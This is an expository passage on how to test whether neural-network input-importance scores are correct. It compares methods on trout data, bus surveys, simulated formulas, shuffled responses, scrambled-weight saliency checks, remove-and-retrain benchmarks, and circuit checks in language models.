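For the example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), Garson's algorithm assigns 67% of the importance to input a, and the connection-weight score assigns it none. To choose between such scores, we need a right answer to compare them with. Researchers have compared scores with those of other methods, the formula used to generate simulated data, scores for a scrambled network, and the accuracy of networks retrained without the top-ranked inputs. These comparisons check different things, and a score can describe the data correctly but the network incorrectly, or the reverse.

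### Seven methods on one set of trout data

In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek applied seven methods to networks that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. Four were partial derivatives, Garson's algorithm, adding noise to an input, and Lek's profiles. The other three were stepwise methods, which add or remove inputs and record the change in error.

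They found partial derivatives the most useful because these gave the most complete results, followed by the profiles. Noise and Garson's algorithm ranked the inputs well but were unstable, and the stepwise methods came last. These are judgements about how informative and stable the methods are. They could not check whether any method ranked the inputs correctly, because nobody knows how much each habitat feature really matters to trout. Dimopoulos and Lek had also helped develop the two methods rated highest.

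Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share a flaw. In the example network, Garson's algorithm and the squared-weight score of Özesmi and colleagues both rank a above b, because neither accounts for the two paths from a opposing each other. In the trout study, two of the stepwise methods gave exactly the same results: deleting an input's weights from the trained network and holding the input at its mean. If the inputs were standardised to a mean of zero, these operations would be identical, so their agreement would not be evidence that the scores are right.

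Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Loh and Zhou (2021), in *Variable Importance Scores*, used 12 methods, mostly based on decision trees, to rank 20 variables by their importance for predicting death in hospital among 31,461 COVID-19 patients. Seven methods ranked age, kidney disease and a general index of illness as the top three. But none ranked chronic lung disease in the top ten, although an earlier regression had found its effect statistically significant. Ten methods ranked cerebrovascular disease in the top ten, although the regression had found no significant effect.

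The two analyses measured different things. The regression tested whether each disease had a detectable effect within an age group, and it left out the general index. The importance scores included this index, which is calculated from the individual diseases, so it can receive some of the importance that belongs to them. Averaging the 12 rankings would not resolve the disagreement because, as Loh and Zhou point out, averaging assumes that all the methods are equally good.

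### Fifty networks trained on one bus survey

Scores can also disagree because the networks differ. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, used a survey of 858 bus passengers in Granada, who rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. They trained 50 networks at each size from one to 30 hidden units and chose the size with the lowest average error, six units. Then they applied four methods to all 50 six-unit networks, which differed only in their random starting weights.

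The rankings varied greatly from one network to the next. With partial derivatives, almost any aspect could have any importance between 0% and 100%. Lek's profiles and the noise method were steadier for some aspects. The frequency of buses, for example, always scored above 70% with the profiles. When de Oña and Garrido averaged the scores over the 50 networks, the four methods gave similar rankings. The table shows six of the 12 aspects, as percentages of the highest score:

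| Aspect | Profiles | Noise | Connection weights | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | 78 | 64 | 76 | 73 |
| Information | 64 | 43 | 67 | 71 |
| Proximity of stops | 60 | 23 | 55 | 58 |
| Accessibility | 17 | 8 | 15 | 37 |
| Cleanliness | 3 | 7 | 27 | 44 |

Across all 12 aspects, the rank correlation between any two methods ranges from 0.90 to 0.98. The percentages agree less well. For example, cleanliness scores 3% with one method and 44% with another.

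The averages describe what networks trained on this survey tend to rely on, which helps a bus company decide what to improve. But if the company used one of the 50 networks to make decisions, the average ranking could be quite wrong about that network, and a score that differed from the average might be correct. De Oña and Garrido found that the methods agreed with each other and with earlier studies that used other techniques, and they took this as support for their approach. The agreement supports the conclusions about passengers more than it supports the scores for single networks.

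### Simulated data with a known formula

Olden and colleagues objected to the trout comparison because the true importance of the inputs was unknown. In 2004 they repeated it on simulated data with relationships they had defined. They tested the same seven methods and the connection-weight score, which Olden and Jackson had introduced two years earlier.

The average similarity between the estimated and true rankings was 0.92 for the connection weights method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only the connection weights method consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs, or none. Garson's algorithm performed worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

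This is better evidence than the trout data, but the winner can depend on which relationships one simulates. Two small networks, with a and b between −1 and 1, illustrate this:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 5 tanh(0.2a + 0.1b) − 4 tanh(0.2a − 0.1b) | tanh(a + 1) − tanh(a − 1) + 0.2 tanh(b) |
| What it computes | Almost exactly 0.2a + 0.9b | A hump that peaks at a = 0, plus a small effect of b |
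| More important input | b | a |
| Garson's algorithm, a and b | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |
| Connection weights, a and b | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0 and 0.2 |

In the first network, the connection-weight scores are correct and Garson's algorithm gives the wrong order. The weights are so small that the hidden units stay near the centre of their curves, where the connection-weight score equals the gradient. In the second network, input a accounts for 82% of the output's variance over the nine points with a and b in {−1, 0, 1}. But its connection-weight score is 0, because the output rises and then falls, and the two paths cancel. Garson's algorithm gets the order right because paths cannot cancel in its calculation. Simulations will therefore favour connection weights when the relationships are nearly linear, but not when they have many humps.

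Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reached the opposite conclusion to Olden and colleagues. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared the same methodological flaws, and presented a simulation designed to avoid them, in which Garson's algorithm did better than connection weights in every sample. Software documentation has nevertheless repeated the earlier conclusion. A manual page on RDocumentation, a website for users of the statistical language R, describes connection weights as having consistently outperformed Garson's algorithm on simulated data.

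Many of these comparisons favoured a method that their authors had developed:

| Comparison | Data | Favoured method | Developed by an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gevrey and colleagues | Real | Partial derivatives | Yes |
| Olden and colleagues | Simulated | Connection weights | Yes |
| Kemp and colleagues | Simulated | Randomising an input | Yes |
| Fischer | Simulated | Garson's algorithm | No |

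Montaño and Palmer (2003), in *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, judged their own slope-based method the best overall for both quantitative and discrete inputs. *Algorithmic approaches for studies of variable influence, contribution and selection* (2000) reported that its results closely resembled the functions used to generate its synthetic data, and concluded that networks can be highly transparent.

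This can happen without anyone choosing the data unfairly, because people who develop a method usually have a certain kind of relationship in mind and are likely to simulate that kind. A more convincing comparison would use many kinds of relationship, chosen by someone with no method of their own to defend.

Testing scores against a known formula can also mislead, because the formula describes the data and the scores are supposed to describe the network. If y = x₁ + x₂ but the two inputs are always equal, a network may have learned 2x₁ instead. Its correct scores, 2 and 0, would then fail the test. Simulated data are therefore a fair test only if the network has learned the formula itself, as the networks in Borgonovo and colleagues' ten-input test probably had.

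### Making every input irrelevant

Shuffling the response among the cases in a real dataset removes its relation to every input, so a fair method should then give every input the same score on average. To look for bias, Loh and Zhou shuffled the response in the COVID-19 data 1,000 times, kept the patients' other records unchanged, and averaged each variable's score.

This and their simulations showed that eight of the 12 methods favoured some types of variable even when no variable mattered. Some tree methods, for instance, favour variables that offer more places to split the data. GUIDE, Loh's own method, corrects for such bias by dividing each score by its average on shuffled data. Other methods could use the same correction, but it requires training many more models.

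None of the 12 methods used a neural network, but the test does not depend on anything specific to trees. Olden and Jackson's randomization test already involves training networks on shuffled responses, and the same runs could show whether a scoring method favours certain inputs.

An unbiased score can still measure something other than what its user wants. Loh and Zhou compared the scores with two kinds of predictive power: marginal power, which is how well a variable predicts the response alone, and conditional power, which is how much it improves prediction when added to the other variables. Many methods' scores followed marginal power more closely. These scores could mislead someone deciding which measurement to stop collecting, because that decision depends on conditional power.

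### Scrambling the network

For pictures, no simple formula gives a right answer to check against, so researchers long judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how unreliable this is by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses no information about the classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

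They proposed two tests. The model parameter test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute the saliency map of a picture for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original one.

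They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. The networks included the large image classifier Inception v3 and smaller classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

The data test resembles Olden and Jackson's procedure. Researchers shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new pictures is then no better than guessing. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how pictures relate to their correct labels.

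The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM makes a coarse map from the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a possible explanation from theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture.

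The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The example network shows how absolute values can hide such a change. At (0.5, 1), its sensitivities are −1.86 for a and 1.07 for b. Changing hidden unit 2's output weight from −1 to 1 gives a very different function, tanh(2a + b) + tanh(2a − b), with sensitivities of 2.14 and −0.93. Both signs reverse, but a map of absolute values would still show a as the stronger input.

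Even GradCAM's success depends on how similarity is measured. Its maps for Inception v3 remained about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed when measured by the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two pictures. This may be because coarse, smooth maps tend to resemble one another.

### What passing and failing mean

A map that stays the same for every set of weights can't help anyone find a fault in the weights, so guided backpropagation is hard to defend for that purpose. Preserving the outline of a picture is less clearly a fault in Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. If black is stored as 0 and serves as the baseline, the map of a white digit on a black background will have the shape of the digit whatever the weights are. This is correct for a method that measures differences from black, but the shape is not evidence that the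 network has recognised the digit.

The label test has a similar complication. A network that memorises wrong labels still has to tell the pictures apart, and it may use the same objects as a properly trained network to do so, so some similarity between their maps could be accurate.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method's importance scores are right, because the tests only require its map to change with the weights. A method that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and drew the resulting numbers would pass the model parameter test perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as checks to run before using a method, and they are most useful for ruling methods out.

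### Deleting the top-ranked pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how much accuracy the network loses. If the scores are right, it should lose more than it would from deleting random inputs. As with Zeiler and Fergus's grey squares, though, the network may fail because the altered picture is unlike its training data rather than because it lacks the deleted information.

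In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these effects by training new networks on the altered pictures. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute the importance of every pixel in every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
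3. Train a new network from random weights on each version, and measure its accuracy on test pictures altered in the same way.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the average accuracy with the result of replacing random pixels.

They used ResNet-50 on three collections of photographs and tested 18 scoring methods, which meant training about 1,350 networks.

ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels in each picture were replaced, retrained networks still classified 63.53% correctly. The remaining pixels in a 224 × 224 picture are about as many as in a complete 71 × 71 picture, and they are scattered over the whole scene, so a network can learn to recognise objects from them. Accuracy fell far more without retraining, which suggests that much of the loss of accuracy in the older kind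 of test comes from the unfamiliar pictures.

Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, did worse than a single gradient map, although it took 15 times as many gradient computations. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, clearly beat random rankings on all three collections.

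The average of the squared gradients equals the square of their average plus their variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared combines the information in SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Since SmoothGrad did badly and VarGrad did well, the useful part seems to be how much a pixel's gradient fluctuates. Signs may also matter, because ranking pixels by their signed averages would put those with large negative values last, even though the output depends strongly on them.

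### What retraining confounds

The test measures the accuracy of the retrained network, which did not produce the scores. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues delete different proportions of the pixels because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last of a group of redundant pixels is gone.

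The example network shows that retraining can reverse a ranking. The table gives the mean squared error over the nine points after deleting one input, with the network's own outputs as the correct answers:

| Deleted input | Set to 0, no retraining | Best possible model without it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Deleting a does more damage if the network isn't retrained, but deleting b does more damage if it is, because b alone predicts the output fairly well and a alone doesn't predict it at all. The middle column shows how much this network relies on each input, and the last column shows how much information about the output remains in the data without that input.

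Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has the same ambiguity. Each case had 16 inputs, given by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

where z, η and ε were random and the correct answer was whether z was positive. The list a was nonzero for only four inputs, so only these contained any trace of z. A linear model learned the task. Hooker and colleagues then deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contained no trace of z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed the same until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only the retrained test had recognised the ranking as bad.

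But the original model probably relied on those 12 inputs. The term dη adds the same random disturbance to all 16 inputs, in different proportions, and it is typically about ten times as large as the signal. To recover z, a linear model has to cancel η, which it does best by using all 16 inputs. Deleting some of the 12 without retraining leaves part of the disturbance uncancelled, so accuracy falls. A retrained model can cancel it using only the four informative inputs. The ranking that fails under ROAR is wrong about which inputs contain information on z, but the first model really did lose accuracy quickly when those inputs were deleted without retraining. The second input in Ableidinger's ridge regression had the same role as these 12.

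In photographs, the shape of the deleted region can also reveal what the image shows. If a method correctly identifies all the pixels of a dog, deleting them leaves a dog-shaped hole, whereas deleting random pixels leaves no such outline. A new network can learn to recognise dogs by the hole, so ROAR would penalise the method for being accurate.

### An earlier retraining test

Ecologists used retraining to check importance scores 13 years before ROAR. *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology* (Watts and Worner, 2006) described networks that used 135 climate variables to predict whether an insect pest was present in each of 459 regions. Watts and Worner trained 1,000 networks for each of four species, including the green peach aphid and the common fruit fly, and ranked the variables by their average connection-weight scores.

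They then kept the top-ranked variables, whereas ROAR deletes them. For each species, they chose enough variables to account for 10% of the total score, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. For the green peach aphid, this meant between 4 and 86 variables. They trained new networks on each selection and compared them with networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen variables. The networks trained on the selected variables were significantly more accurate in all 36 comparisons.

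This result is more favourable to connection weights than ROAR was to plain gradients, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Watts and Worner averaged their scores over 1,000 networks, which removes much of the variation that de Oña and Garrido found. They also ranked variables across a whole dataset, whereas a saliency map ranks the pixels of one picture. They reported accuracy on the training data because they wanted to know how the variables affected learning. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether the selected variables also predict better for new regions.

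Testing a ranking by keeping only the top inputs can give a different result from testing it by deleting them. If two variables are copies of each other, keeping either one is enough for good accuracy, and deleting just one does not lower it. A ranking with one copy at the top would therefore pass the first test but might fail the second.

### Whether the scores help people

Hooker and colleagues note that researchers often compare methods by asking whether people find their rankings meaningful. But the edge detector's pictures look meaningful and contain no information about the network. De Oña and Garrido recommend asking an expert which method's percentages are closest to what one would expect. That may be sensible for a report on bus services, but a method chosen this way is unlikely to reveal that a network has learned something unexpected.

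A better test of usefulness is to ask people to predict what the network will do, with and without the scores. Whether the scores help depends on what people are asked to predict. At (0.5, 1) in the example network, the sensitivities are −1.86 for a and 1.07 for b, so someone who sees them can correctly predict that raising a slightly will lower the output. They can also estimate that setting b to 0 will lower the output by 1.07, close to the actual fall of 0.96. The Integrated Gradients score for b, 1.48, is a correct share of the effect of removing both inputs together, but someone who used it to predict the effect of removing only b would overestimate the fall.

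Such a study also needs a control group that sees the network's predictions but no scores, since people can often guess a classifier's output from the picture alone. A second control group could see a map from an edge detector or a scrambled network. If people do equally well with that map, they have learned nothing about the network from the real one.

### The same tests for language models

Circuits in language models raise the same question of what counts as a right answer, and some of the studies described earlier used versions of these tests. Conmy and colleagues built tiny transformers to run known programs. These provide a known-answer test in which the answer describes the network itself, which avoids the main weakness of simulated data. But a hand-built transformer may be organised differently from a trained one, so a method that recovers its circuit perfectly could still fail on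 GPT-2.

Drori's nonsense task is closest to a test with shuffled labels. It provides a baseline for circuit size. If the circuit for a real task is much smaller than the one for a nonsense task, that is better evidence for the circuit than accuracy alone.

Drori, with sentences about two people of the same gender, and Gao and colleagues, with a prediction about long nested lists, each tested a circuit on inputs that the search had not used. Such checks need neither a known formula nor a retrained network, because the original model's behaviour on the new inputs is the right answer. Older importance scores could be checked this way too. If a score implies that a network ignores an input, one can change that input in new cases and see whether the output stays the same.
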